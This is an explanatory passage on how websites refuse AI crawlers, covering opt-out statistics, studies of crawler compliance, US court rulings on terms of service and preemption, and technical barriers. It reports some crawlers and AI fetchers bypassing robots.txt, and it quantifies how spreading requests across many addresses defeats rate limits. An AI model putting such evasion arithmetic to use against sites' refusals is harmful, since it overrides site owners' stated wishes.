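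The choice of definition matters even more for terms of service. Lawenda estimates that between 0.005 and 0.092 percent of sites refuse AI training or text mining in their terms, while Longpre and colleagues found that terms restrict 45 percent of C4. Lawenda counted only clauses about AI training or text mining, and looked at the whole web, where many sites have no terms page. Longpre and colleagues counted any ban on crawling and weighted sites by their amount of text, and the sites with the most text tend to employ lawyers.

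A list of sites taken from Common Crawl leaves out many that refuse AI training. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so sites that bar it seldom get into the archive. Lawenda measured how many opt-outs this misses with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, which publishes its full list. Among sites missing from Common Crawl, 4.78 percent opted out, compared with 2.94 percent of those it had recorded. The archive-based list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. It also exaggerated Shoptet's role, because Shoptet's robots.txt line does not bar CCBot and its shops stay in the archive.

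These counts all omit sites that block crawlers at the server without mentioning them in robots.txt, so they all underestimate how many sites refuse by any means.

### The AI Overviews switch

Sites that refuse training do not necessarily refuse every use of their pages by AI. On 31 August 2026, Google gave all sites a switch that removes them from AI Overviews without affecting their place in ordinary search. Publishers had demanded such a switch for years, so one might have expected those that already blocked AI crawlers to use it.

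Very few sites left AI Overviews when a switch allowed them to. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) examined 14,871 sites that blocked at least one AI crawler, using records of each site's 50 most recent citations in AI Overviews. A week after the switch opened, more than 99.5 percent were still being cited, so at most about 74 could have left altogether. Archived results pages for 129,000 search terms showed no rise through mid-November in the share of sites that ranked in the top ten but went uncited, either among sites that blocked Google-Extended or among those that blocked nothing.

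Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu had to infer from missing citations that a site had opted out. The method worked in the one case where an owner announced opting out. Zyppy, a search marketing firm, was cited in six of the ten AI Overviews where it ranked shortly before the switch opened, and in none of seven while it had opted out. But the method could miss a site that opted out for two weeks between captures, and it would still count a site as present if it withdrew only one directory.

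Liu argues that a site loses little or nothing by refusing AI training, but that refusing to be cited in AI answers gives up some visibility and a few clicks and lets a competitor be cited instead. Two randomised experiments that Liu cites found that AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40 percent on searches where they appear. A single publisher cannot recover those clicks by leaving AI Overviews, because Google will still write the summary from other sources. The result might be different if every publisher in a field left at once.

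Another possible explanation is that some owners blocked Google-Extended without knowing that AI Overviews need a separate setting in a separate Google tool. Nearly two thirds of the sites in Liu's data that block Google-Extended do so through Cloudflare's managed file, which takes one click and bars a whole list of crawlers. Eleven weeks is also a short time for large publishers to change a policy. Still, the result counts against the assumption that publishers would leave AI search if Google let them. Among publishers and news sites alone, Liu found no clear fall in citations either.

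### Whether crawlers obey

Researchers test whether crawlers comply by publishing rules on sites they control and reading the server logs. Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University (2025) recorded anonymised traffic to 36 websites over 40 days and tried four increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one of them. They started with the site's ordinary file, then requested that bots slow down, then limited them to part of the site, and finally banned them from all of it. They concluded that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules, and that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt at all.

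The conclusion depends on how they score compliance. Under the total ban, the only thing a crawler may fetch is robots.txt itself, so the score is the number of requests for robots.txt divided by all the crawler's requests:

compliance = requests for robots.txt ÷ all requests

A crawler that checks robots.txt four times a day for ten days and also fetches ten forbidden pages makes 50 requests, 40 of them for robots.txt, so its score is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. A crawler that checks the file once and fetches one forbidden page scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The second crawler took a tenth as many forbidden pages, but its lower score makes it look much less compliant. A crawler that reads the ban and leaves scores 1 but adds only one line to the log, and a crawler that never visits adds none.

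The score also measures different things under different versions of the file, so low scores under different rules cannot be compared directly. When the rule asks crawlers to slow down, the score measures the timing of their requests. AI data scrapers, the group that matters most for training, had their highest score, 0.771, under the total ban. For this group at least, that casts doubt on the headline finding that crawlers comply less with stricter rules. Even so, a score of 0.771 means that about 23 of every 100 requests were forbidden.

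Kim and colleagues also rely largely on the names that bots declare. A scraper that falsely calls itself GPTBot lowers GPTBot's score, and one that poses as an ordinary browser is not counted under any AI company's name. The study may therefore overstate or understate a given company's compliance, but it almost certainly misses the least scrupulous scrapers.

Liu and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago, tested whether crawlers took anything they had been told not to take. They built two small websites, one that barred all crawlers with a wildcard rule and one that barred AI crawlers by name. They waited from September 2024 to March 2025 and compared visitors' IP addresses with those that each crawler's company publishes or that others had reported for that crawler.

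Nine AI crawlers visited during the test, and seven complied with robots.txt: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider, operated by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, fetched robots.txt but did not follow it. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file, although nobody on the research team had asked ChatGPT to visit. PerplexityBot never visited, so the test provides no evidence of whether it complies.

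This is the clearest evidence that the large American developers' training crawlers do what their owners promise. But it comes from two new websites with a few pages of text and images, which give a company little reason to break its promises. A company might treat a newspaper's archive differently. Server logs also can't test compliance with Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended, since neither changes what a crawler fetches. Only Google can observe whether it leaves refused pages out of Gemini's training data.

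Cui and colleagues tried to get around this problem by testing the models. They gave a model one sentence from an article on a site that bars AI crawlers and asked it to produce the next. Gemini 1.0 Pro came very close to the original for 112 of 1,796 sentences. This is weak evidence that crawlers ignored the sites' rules. All 1,796 sentences date from before 10 May 2023, when neither GPTBot nor Google-Extended existed, so a developer could have copied them before any site could block either one by name. For the commercial models, the prompt also listed words that the next sentence had to contain, which makes a close match easier.

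Site owners who rely on companies' documentation to refuse AI crawlers can also end up blocking the wrong names. Meta's documentation describes a crawler called Meta-ExternalFetcher for pages that users request, but Liu and colleagues never saw it. Meta used two other names, FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent, for both training and user requests. When Cui and colleagues asked Gemini's Deep Research feature to look at their site, the visitor identified itself as "Google", which was not on Google's list of crawlers.

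### Pages fetched for a user

The companies' promises cover training and search crawlers much better than they cover programs that open a page at a user's request. Liu et al. and Cui et al. compiled the published policies in 2025, and PPC Land (2026) describes the policies on user requests as of August 2026.

| Company | Training and search crawlers | Pages fetched for a user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Follow robots.txt | Rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User |
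| Anthropic | Follow robots.txt | Claude-User follows robots.txt |
| Google | Follow robots.txt | Generally ignore robots.txt |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot follows robots.txt | Rules may not apply to Perplexity-User |
| Meta | FacebookBot follows robots.txt | No commitment for Meta-ExternalFetcher |
| ByteDance | No published policy for Bytespider | No published policy |

The studies disagree on whether Perplexity promises to comply. Kim and colleagues list it as making no promise, whereas the other two studies found a promise in its documentation for PerplexityBot.

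Google and Perplexity, like OpenAI, justify the exception by pointing out that a person asked for the page. They see the fetch as closer to browsing than to crawling, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. Critics reply that the person often never sees the page, because the assistant reads it and passes on an answer, so the site loses the reader and the advertising revenue. Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute is over which one should determine whether robots.txt applies. Anthropic applies robots.txt to these fetches, which shows that a company can do so and still run a popular assistant.

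OpenAI used to make the same commitment, but tests from that period gave conflicting results on whether it complied. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to open pages on their forbidden sites. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and did not request the pages. In March 2025, Cui and colleagues set up a site that barred ChatGPT-User from one directory and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in it. The log shows requests for robots.txt and the forbidden page within the same second. The two tests used different rules and very few requests, so they cannot show whether OpenAI had changed its practice or ChatGPT had made a mistake.

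Cui and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for current prices and chart rankings on five sites that barred ChatGPT-User, including Amazon and Billboard. It answered correctly 36 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the site. They treat this as proof of access, but some answers could have come from a search index or another page that repeated the price, so the log from their own server is better evidence. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the promise from its documentation, so a visit like the one in that log no longer breaks any stated policy.

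Smaller companies were much less likely than the large developers to obey robots.txt. ChatGPT lets outside firms build apps that fetch web pages through their own servers, and Liu and colleagues found 23 such fetchers among the 5,000 most popular apps. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one reliably read and obeyed it. A forum that bars ChatGPT-User would still be open to almost all of these fetchers, which use names its operators have no way of knowing.

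The most recent figures come from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells AI companies access to their pages. PPC Land reports that in the first half of 2026 about 15 percent of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached URLs those sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot (the search company You.com's crawler) each opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt. ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites.

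TollBit benefits from high figures, since publishers who believe that robots.txt does not work are likely customers. Its method also produces high figures because it counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the company's policy. A visit by ChatGPT-User that OpenAI openly reserves the right to make counts the same as one by a crawler whose operator had promised to stay out. The figures are evidence that sites cannot keep assistants out with robots.txt, but they do not measure compliance by training crawlers such as GPTBot, which TollBit's count of page fetchers excludes.

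Low bypass figures also need careful interpretation, because a fetcher can break a rule only where a site has written one. In TollBit's data, 9 percent of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America. A newer fetcher with few recorded bypasses may be complying with the rules, or site owners may not have heard of it yet and so have not disallowed it.

OpenAI says in its documentation that it honours a site's refusal of OAI-SearchBot, so a forum that blocks both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, apart from the occasional plain link. Under the exception for user requests, ChatGPT may still open the forum's threads whenever a user asks it to.

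## Terms of service as contracts against scraping

A forum that cannot keep OpenAI's ChatGPT-User or a training crawler out with robots.txt may still be able to sue if the crawler's operator accepted terms of service that forbid the visit. To win, the forum has to show that a contract exists, that a clause covers what the crawler did, and that the breach caused harm. In the United States, it must also overcome preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims, including contract claims, that duplicate or obstruct it. Judges have rejected claims against scrapers on this ground.

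Many sites' terms include a general ban on scraping. X, formerly Twitter, had a typical one, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). It prohibited "scraping the Services in any form, for any purpose" without X's written consent. Reddit's user agreement allows crawlers that follow its robots.txt file but prohibits scraping without written consent. In its *Motion to Remand* (2025), a brief in its lawsuit against Anthropic, Reddit also relied on a ban on commercial exploitation of its content.

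Clauses about AI are newer. In 2023 the *New York Times* added a ban on using its content for "training a machine learning or artificial intelligence (AI) system". Other clauses forbid competing uses. OpenAI, for example, bars customers from using its models' output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI".

### How a contract forms online

The simplest case is click-through assent, in which a visitor registers for an account and presses a button to accept the terms. Courts generally enforce these contracts even against people who never read them. Many sites also claim that people agree to the terms just by viewing the site, as X did.

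Lawyers call this second arrangement browsewrap, and courts are more sceptical of it. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, restated the rule that a site can enforce its terms against a visitor who actually knew of them. Otherwise the site has to show that it gave reasonably conspicuous notice and that the visitor took some action, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously expressed agreement. A small link at the foot of a page seldom meets that standard. When X sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, Bright Data relied on this point and argued that contract law "enforces agreements, not one-sided demands", according to Courthouse News.

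A crawler that never logs in does not click to accept a site's terms, but a contract is possible without a click. California and most other states have adopted a statute that lets companies make contracts through software even when nobody reviews what the software does. The site still needs evidence that the company behind the crawler knew of the terms. X had such evidence against Bright Data, which had registered an account and accepted the terms as early as February 2016. Bright Data later said it had closed the account, but Judge William Alsup held that this made no difference, because the company knew what the terms prohibited and went on scraping.

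The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, had reached a similar result in 2004 in *Register.com v. Verio*. Verio used a program to query Register's database of domain-name owners every day, and Register sent its terms with each answer. Verio argued that it had never agreed to the terms because it saw them only after receiving the data. The court thought this might excuse the first few queries but not the later ones. It compared Verio to a visitor who keeps taking apples from a roadside stand after seeing the price sign.

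A site might try to use the crawl to prove that the developer knew its terms. A crawler that copies a whole forum probably copies the terms page too, so the developer has the contract, and its model may even reproduce the text. This could persuade a judge if the developer's staff had reviewed the site before crawling it. It is weak evidence in an ordinary web crawl, because a company knows what its people know, and nobody reads most of the billions of pages. The crawler may also copy the terms page after the posts, or miss it, since crawlers such as CCBot take only a sample of each site. A developer that gets the terms page and the posts only from Common Crawl has done nothing on the site that could count as agreement.

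A letter to the developer's lawyers or a public statement by the developer is much better evidence of knowledge. According to Reddit, an Anthropic spokesperson said in July 2024 that Reddit had been on the company's crawling block list since mid-May, which suggests that Anthropic already knew of Reddit's objections.

A scraper's full knowledge of a site's terms does not help the site if the terms do not cover what the scraper did. Meta sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram, where Bright Data had accounts and had accepted the terms. But in January 2024, federal judge Edward Chen in San Francisco ruled for Bright Data in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd*. Chen read the terms as governing what people do as users of the two services. The terms did not prohibit scraping public data while logged out, according to Proskauer, Bright Data's law firm, and Meta did not prove that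 Bright Data had scraped while logged in.

Bright Data already knew Meta's terms, so a copy of the terms page in its files would have made no difference. The ruling depended on Meta's wording, and other sites can avoid the problem by writing broader terms. X's terms covered people who only view its pages, and Alsup accepted that those terms bound Bright Data. He still dismissed X's whole complaint in May 2024, partly because of preemption.

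### The two kinds of preemption

Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly preempts, or overrides, a state-law claim when the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim asserts a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Those include the rights to copy, adapt, distribute and publicly display a work. To decide whether a state-law right is equivalent, courts ask whether the claim requires proof of an extra element, beyond copying or another of those acts, that changes the nature of the claim.

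Conflict preemption comes from the constitutional principle that federal law overrides state law. It applies when enforcing a state-law right would obstruct what Congress meant to achieve, even if the right is not equivalent to copyright.

Suppose the forum with the washing-machine post has this clause: "You may not use posts from this site to train an AI model." A developer that accepted the terms trains on the posts anyway, and the forum sues for breach of contract. A court applying the extra-element test would go through four steps:

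1. It would ask whether copyright covers this kind of material. Written posts qualify. The repair method gets no protection of its own, but the Ninth Circuit treats ideas written down in a work as falling within the subject matter of copyright, so the forum cannot escape the test by saying that it is only protecting facts.
2. It would list what the forum has to prove, which is that the developer agreed to the terms, copied the posts and trained on them.
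3. It would remove whatever a copyright owner would also have to prove. Copying drops out, which leaves the agreement and the training.
4. It would ask whether either of these changes the nature of the claim.

Courts disagree about whether copyright law preempts a contract claim based only on a promise not to copy. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence on a telephone directory sold on CD-ROM against a buyer who put the listings online. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only those who accept it. The Second Circuit has been less willing to treat such a promise as the extra element that a claim needs to avoid preemption.

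The forum's ban on training is more likely to survive express preemption. Copyright owners have no general right to control how people use a work, and the Ninth Circuit relied on this in *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005). Altera licensed its chip-design software on condition that customers use the resulting files only with Altera's chips. Clear Logic got customers to send it the files so that it could make competing chips. The court held that Altera was enforcing a limit on use rather than copying. By that reasoning, the forum's clause could survive in California. A New York judge might say that training starts with copying and that the forum's real complaint is about unauthorised copying.

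The clause's wording matters. If it said only "You may not copy posts", the agreement would be the only thing left at the fourth step. If it said "You may not send automated requests after we tell you to stop", the claim would concern the forum's servers and have little to do with copyright.

A clause that survives the extra-element test may still fail because of conflict preemption. The forum's clause differs from copyright because it forbids something copyright law may allow. If training is fair use, the exception that lets people use copyrighted work without permission, the forum is using a contract to take that freedom away from everyone who visits its site. Going further beyond copyright therefore helps a clause survive express preemption but makes it more vulnerable to conflict preemption.

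### How courts have ruled

Genius, a song lyrics website, lost its case because of express preemption. It suspected Google of copying its transcriptions for the lyrics shown above search results. To prove it, Genius alternated straight and curly apostrophes in some lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and it found the same pattern on Google. Songwriters and publishers own the copyright in the lyrics, so Genius could not sue for infringement. Instead, it sued Google and LyricFind, Google's lyrics supplier, in New York state court, partly for breaching its terms, which forbade commercial copying.

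Google moved *ML Genius v. Google* to federal court and won. In March 2022 the Second Circuit agreed that Genius's contract claim was a copyright claim in substance, because the promise Google had allegedly broken was a promise not to copy. The ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later panels, though lower courts often follow such orders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

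X lost its claims about copying because of conflict preemption. Alsup identified three conflicts with the Copyright Act:

- X has only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts. Through its terms, X was trying to acquire a right to keep others from copying, for example, a photograph that its owner had posted for anyone to see.
- Anyone who wanted to make fair use of a post would have needed X's permission and might have had to pay for it.
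- X was also claiming control over likes, user names and short comments, which copyright leaves free for all.

Alsup reasoned that X did not take ownership of its users' posts because doing so would endanger the legal protections that platforms have for content that belongs to others. X wanted to keep those protections and also to exclude people as an owner could.

A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, calls the point about fair use the crux of the ruling. It says critics could accuse Alsup of coming close to treating fair use as a right, when it is normally only a defence to infringement claims. People also often give up lawful freedoms by contract, as when an employee signs a confidentiality agreement. Alsup answered that a deal negotiated between two sophisticated companies differs from standard terms imposed on hundreds of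 millions of people. But he had also called Bright Data sophisticated when explaining why the terms bound it, so the distinction depends on how X made the contract and how many people it covered. A court could accept that reasoning and still enforce similar terms that a developer had negotiated.

Preemption did not bar X's claims about access to its servers, but Alsup dismissed them because X had not alleged any real damage or, for its claim of fraudulent business practices, any deception. After X added detailed allegations, Alsup (2024), in a second order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, let the access claims proceed that November but again refused the copying claims. Alsup wrote that a historian may object if a rival gains unlawful access to a manuscript, but not if the rival merely copies quotations and raw facts from it. In June 2025, X and Bright Data reported a settlement in principle,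 according to Eslinger (2025) in *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*.

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for breach of contract and four other state-law claims, building its case around access and privacy. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that four of the five claims were really about copyright. The company wrote that Reddit's "mere labels" could not change the substance of the suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*.

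Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court in March 2026 after finding that every claim had an extra element beyond copyright infringement. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) explains her reasoning. The contract claim concerned limits on commercial scraping that go beyond copyright. The claim for unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at another's expense) rested on allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance. Thompson applied the same analysis to unfair competition and to trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone's physical property, here Reddit's servers. The tortious interference claim, that Anthropic had disrupted Reddit's contracts with its users, concerned the users' privacy.

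Four months later, in July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan reached a different result on two of the same kinds of claim, dismissing Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against SerpApi, a scraping company, and Perplexity. The case was about scraping Reddit posts from Google's search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* reports that the judge saw both claims as essentially about unauthorised copying and did not consider bypassing a technical barrier an extra element. Thompson had treated bypassing safeguards as part of what made Reddit's unjust enrichment claim different from copyright. The Manhattan judge allowed a claim that the defendants had conspired to bypass the barrier, because it required proof of an agreement between them.

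| Case | Court | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Genius v. Google | Second Circuit, 2022 | Contract claim preempted | A promise not to copy adds nothing to copyright |
| X v. Bright Data | Federal court, San Francisco, 2024 | Copying claims preempted, access claims allowed | Conflict with the aims of copyright law |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Federal court, San Francisco, March 2026 | None of five claims preempted, case returned to state court | Extra elements of access, privacy and misrepresentation |
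| Reddit v. SerpApi | Federal court, Manhattan, July 2026 | Unjust enrichment and unfair competition preempted, conspiracy allowed | Bypassing a barrier is not an extra element |

The rulings conflict less than the outcomes suggest. Genius sued only over copying, so the Second Circuit did not consider claims about servers or privacy. Alsup allowed X's claims about access, which resemble some of Reddit's claims against Anthropic. The clearest disagreement is over unjust enrichment, where two judges described similar conduct differently.

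### What the Reddit v. Anthropic order decided

Thompson's decision was a remand order, which settles only which court will hear a case. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Thompson as finding that Anthropic and Reddit are "contractually bound" by the user agreement, but Thompson was working from Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain". The lawyer also agreed with Thompson that the user agreement allows bots on the site but prohibits scraping.

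Procedure also favoured Reddit. A defendant usually cannot move a case to federal court just because it has a federal defence, so Anthropic had to show complete preemption, a rare form in which federal law replaces the state claim entirely. Federal judges send the case back if there is any doubt. Conflict preemption, the ground on which X lost its copying claims, cannot justify the move, as Reddit noted in its brief. Thompson's order therefore leaves open whether Reddit's terms conflict with copyright law, and federal appeals courts generally cannot review remand orders of this kind.

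Anthropic has since raised preemption in the state court (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). A demurrer is a request to dismiss a claim on the ground that it would fail even if all the alleged facts were true. Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court heard almost two hours of argument on 12 August 2026, the latest reported stage of the case. He appeared receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule (Miller, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, 2026).

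Privacy is probably Reddit's best route past preemption. Alsup wrote that copyright law should not displace a platform's claims to protect its users' privacy, but he did not believe that this was X's purpose, since X would let others copy posts if they paid. Anthropic can say the same of Reddit, which licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI. Reddit replies that its licences carry conditions. When a user deletes a post, Reddit's software notifies the licensees so that they delete it too, but Anthropic gets no such notice because it refused a licence. This is a better answer than X had, but it helps only with posts that users have deleted or might want to delete.

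### Damages and orders to change a model

A site that proves a breach must also prove a loss. X's first complaint failed on this point because it only asserted that scraping had reduced its server capacity. In its second complaint, X alleged that scrapers accounted for 3 to 5 percent of its total traffic but up to 99 percent of requests to some parts of the site, and that it therefore needed 10 to 20 percent more server capacity, at a cost of over $100 million a year. Alsup accepted this as enough to proceed, though X had yet to show how much of the cost Bright Data had caused.

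For most sites, the cost of serving one AI crawler is small. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped. Reddit pays its content delivery network by the volume of data sent. If each of 100,000 visits transferred half a megabyte, the total would be 50 gigabytes, or five dollars at ten cents a gigabyte. A crawler does more harm if it sends requests fast enough to slow the site for other users, but the site needs server records to prove the slowdown.

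Lost licence fees are potentially worth far more. Reddit says that Anthropic took without paying what Anthropic's competitors had paid for. In the SerpApi case, the Manhattan judge accepted lost licence revenue as a plausible injury, though for a different kind of claim. But a site can charge for a licence only if it has a right to refuse. Bright Data argued that X's lost fees were charges for scraping, so if X had no enforceable right to prevent copying, it had lost nothing. Alsup let X's theory go forward because Bright Data's customers could not have copied the posts without getting access to them, and X sold access too.

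Unjust enrichment bases recovery on the defendant's gain instead of the site's loss. Reddit puts Anthropic's gain in the billions of dollars, but a court would have to decide how much of Claude's value came from Reddit's posts. X has tried to avoid such arguments by fixing damages in its terms, which since November 2024 have set them at $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day beyond what X permits, or 1.5 cents a post. Courts generally enforce such a fixed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss and not a penalty. Defendants can also raise the same preemption defence as they can against any other claim under the terms.

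Reddit has asked for an injunction against Anthropic's use of its content. If Reddit won, the court could fairly easily order Anthropic to stop scraping, delete its stored copies and leave them out of future training. Ordering a change to an existing model would be a much larger step, because the only sure way to remove the posts' influence is to retrain the model without them. A judge would have to weigh that expense against the harm to one site. Courts also usually prefer damages where money can make up for a breach, although damages would not remove the posts from a model.

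Some companies have been ordered to destroy software built from improperly obtained data, but they had agreed to the orders. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, agreed to a $500,000 judgment and an injunction requiring it to destroy the data and the code derived from it. Neither case shows what a judge would impose on the developer of a general-purpose model that had not agreed to the terms, especially since one site's text may be a tiny part of the training data.

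### AI developers' own terms

AI developers also use terms of service to stop others from training on their models' output. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. They mainly want to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its abilities cheaply. Contract formation is much less of a problem here because customers usually register and accept the terms before they can use the model.

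Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford doubt that courts would enforce these bans. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they argue that a model's output is mostly not copyrightable because no human wrote it, so a developer may have nothing to license. OpenAI also assigns whatever rights it has in the output to the customer. A ban on training with that output then looks like an attempt to create by contract an ownership right that copyright law withholds, which was Alsup's objection to X's terms. In the first X ruling, Alsup cited Lemley's earlier work on preemption.

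Henderson and Lemley think that bans on building competing models, because they restrict competition, would do even worse in court than bans on harmful uses such as spreading disinformation. They note that developers had suspended accounts for breaking the terms but had not sued for damages or an injunction. They acknowledge that developers lose a tool against misuse if the terms are unenforceable, but would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

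A developer could respond that its terms protect access to a paid service, as X did in the part of its case that survived. That argument works against a customer who opens accounts under false names to collect millions of answers, but not against someone who finds the answers on a public forum and trains on them without accepting the developer's terms. A developer that sued that person would be in much the same position as a forum suing over text taken from Common Crawl. If Anthropic persuades the California courts that copyright law preempts Reddit's terms, rivals that train on Claude's output can cite the ruling against Anthropic.

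## Blocks, rate limits and logins

Terms of service bind only visitors who accept them, but a server can refuse a request from anyone. The access controls that refuse requests differ mainly in what the server checks. This table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Barrier | What the server checks | Cost to the site and its visitors | Crawlers it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a crawler token | The name in the request | Lost visibility in search or AI answers | Those that give their real name |
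| IP block | The network address | A list to maintain, and innocent people who share an address | Those with known addresses |
| Rate limit | Requests per address over time | Delays for people who share an address | None, but it slows those with few addresses |
| CAPTCHA or browser check | Signs of a person using an ordinary browser | Delay, and trouble for some disabled visitors | Simple scrapers and some automated browsers |
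| Proof of work | The answer to a calculation | A few seconds' wait and some battery | Programs that download pages without running scripts |
| Decoy pages | Whether the visitor already looks like a crawler | A risk of misleading real readers | None, but it wastes their time |
| Login wall | An account | Casual readers and search traffic | Those without an account |
| Closed or priced interface | A key that the site issues | Outside apps and researchers lose access | Those without a key, if the pages are closed too |

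### Names, addresses and limits

Every web request has a user-agent field that identifies the visitor, and GPTBot puts its token there. A site can set its server to return an error to any request containing that token, which blocks the crawler even if its operator ignores robots.txt. Cloudflare sells a feature, described in its *Robotcop*, that turns a site's robots.txt refusals into blocks of this kind.

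Liu and colleagues measured how common such blocks were in October 2024 by requesting the 10,000 most popular sites under an ordinary name and then under two Anthropic tokens. Of these sites, 1,433 (14 percent) refused the Anthropic requests, and only 35 of those also restricted those tokens in robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) applied a similar test to news sites. About 25 percent of reputable sites and about 26 percent of misinformation sites appeared to block ClaudeBot, although the misinformation sites were less likely to restrict AI crawlers in robots.txt.

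Blocking a name is all or nothing, so a forum that blocks Googlebot to avoid training also leaves Google Search.

A site can also block by IP address, the number that identifies a connection. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Common Crawl published the addresses of their crawlers, while Anthropic, ByteDance and Perplexity did not. A site can also use a published list to detect scrapers that pretend to be a known crawler such as GPTBot, because their requests come from addresses that aren't on the list. Blocking every address that belongs to a hosting company stops more scrapers, but also people who browse through a VPN on rented servers.

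Rate limits cap how many pages an address can request in a given time. Suppose the forum with the washing-machine post has 30 million pages and allows each address one page a second, which a human reader would never notice. A crawler at that limit collects 86,400 pages a day. The time for a full copy is:

days = pages ÷ (86,400 × pages per second × number of addresses)

| Limit per address | 1 address | 100 addresses | 10,000 addresses |
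|---|---|---|---|
| 1 page per second | 347 days | 3.5 days | 50 minutes |
| 1 page per 10 seconds | 9.5 years | 35 days | 8.3 hours |

If the forum limits each address to one request a second, a crawler that would need almost a year to copy it from one address could do so in half a week from a hundred. The forum could tighten the limit to one page every ten seconds, but an office of 200 people behind a single address would then have to share that allowance. Under the looser limit, a crawler with 10,000 addresses could send 10,000 requests a second, which might well bring the forum down, so the forum's capacity would matter more than the limit.

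Rate limits also do little to slow a crawler once it has copied a forum, because it then needs only the new pages. If the forum adds 20,000 pages a day, a single address can collect them in under six hours at one page a second.

### Tests of the visitor

Browser checks look for signs that a program is controlling the browser. Cloudflare, for example, compares a request with known bots, runs scripts in the browser and uses machine-learning models to score how likely the request is to be automated, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) found in *Detecting Bot Detection* that 46 percent of the popular sites they successfully scanned looked for at least one trait useful only for revealing automation.

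A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. AI models that can see and reason have undermined new puzzle designs, according to *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025), and scrapers could already pay people to solve the puzzles. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested several barriers against scrapers and AI browsing agents. Some agents passed every barrier, but combining barriers stopped most of the tools. The tests ran from university addresses, which detection systems may flag less often than others, so the same tools might do worse from other addresses.

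Proof of work makes each visitor's device do a calculation before it receives a page. *NGCaptcha* (2025) describes a typical version. The server sends a random value and a difficulty *d*. The browser then looks for a number that, when combined with that value and put through SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, gives a result starting with at least *d* zero bits. The only known way to find one is to keep guessing, which takes about 2^*d* guesses on average. The server can check the answer with one calculation.

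The barrier stops simple scrapers because they do not run the script that does the guessing. Scrapers that do run it pay little for the computing time. With *d* = 20, a browser needs about a million guesses, or two seconds at 500,000 guesses a second. Copying 30 million pages would then take about 16,700 hours of processor time, which costs about $670 at four cents an hour. Raising *d* to 24 would increase the cost to nearly $11,000, but readers would wait about half a minute, and the many who use phones, which are slower than a scraper's servers, would wait longer.

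Sites can serve decoy pages of fake content to visitors they suspect are crawlers, using tools such as Cloudflare's Labyrinth. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) uses altered pages to identify scrapers that conceal who they are. A canary token is generally a unique invented phrase. If a site shows a different one to each visitor and a chatbot later repeats one, the site's operator can tell which visitor supplied the text. Decoys depend on accurate detection, since a reader mistaken for a bot also gets the false page.

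### Logins and closed interfaces

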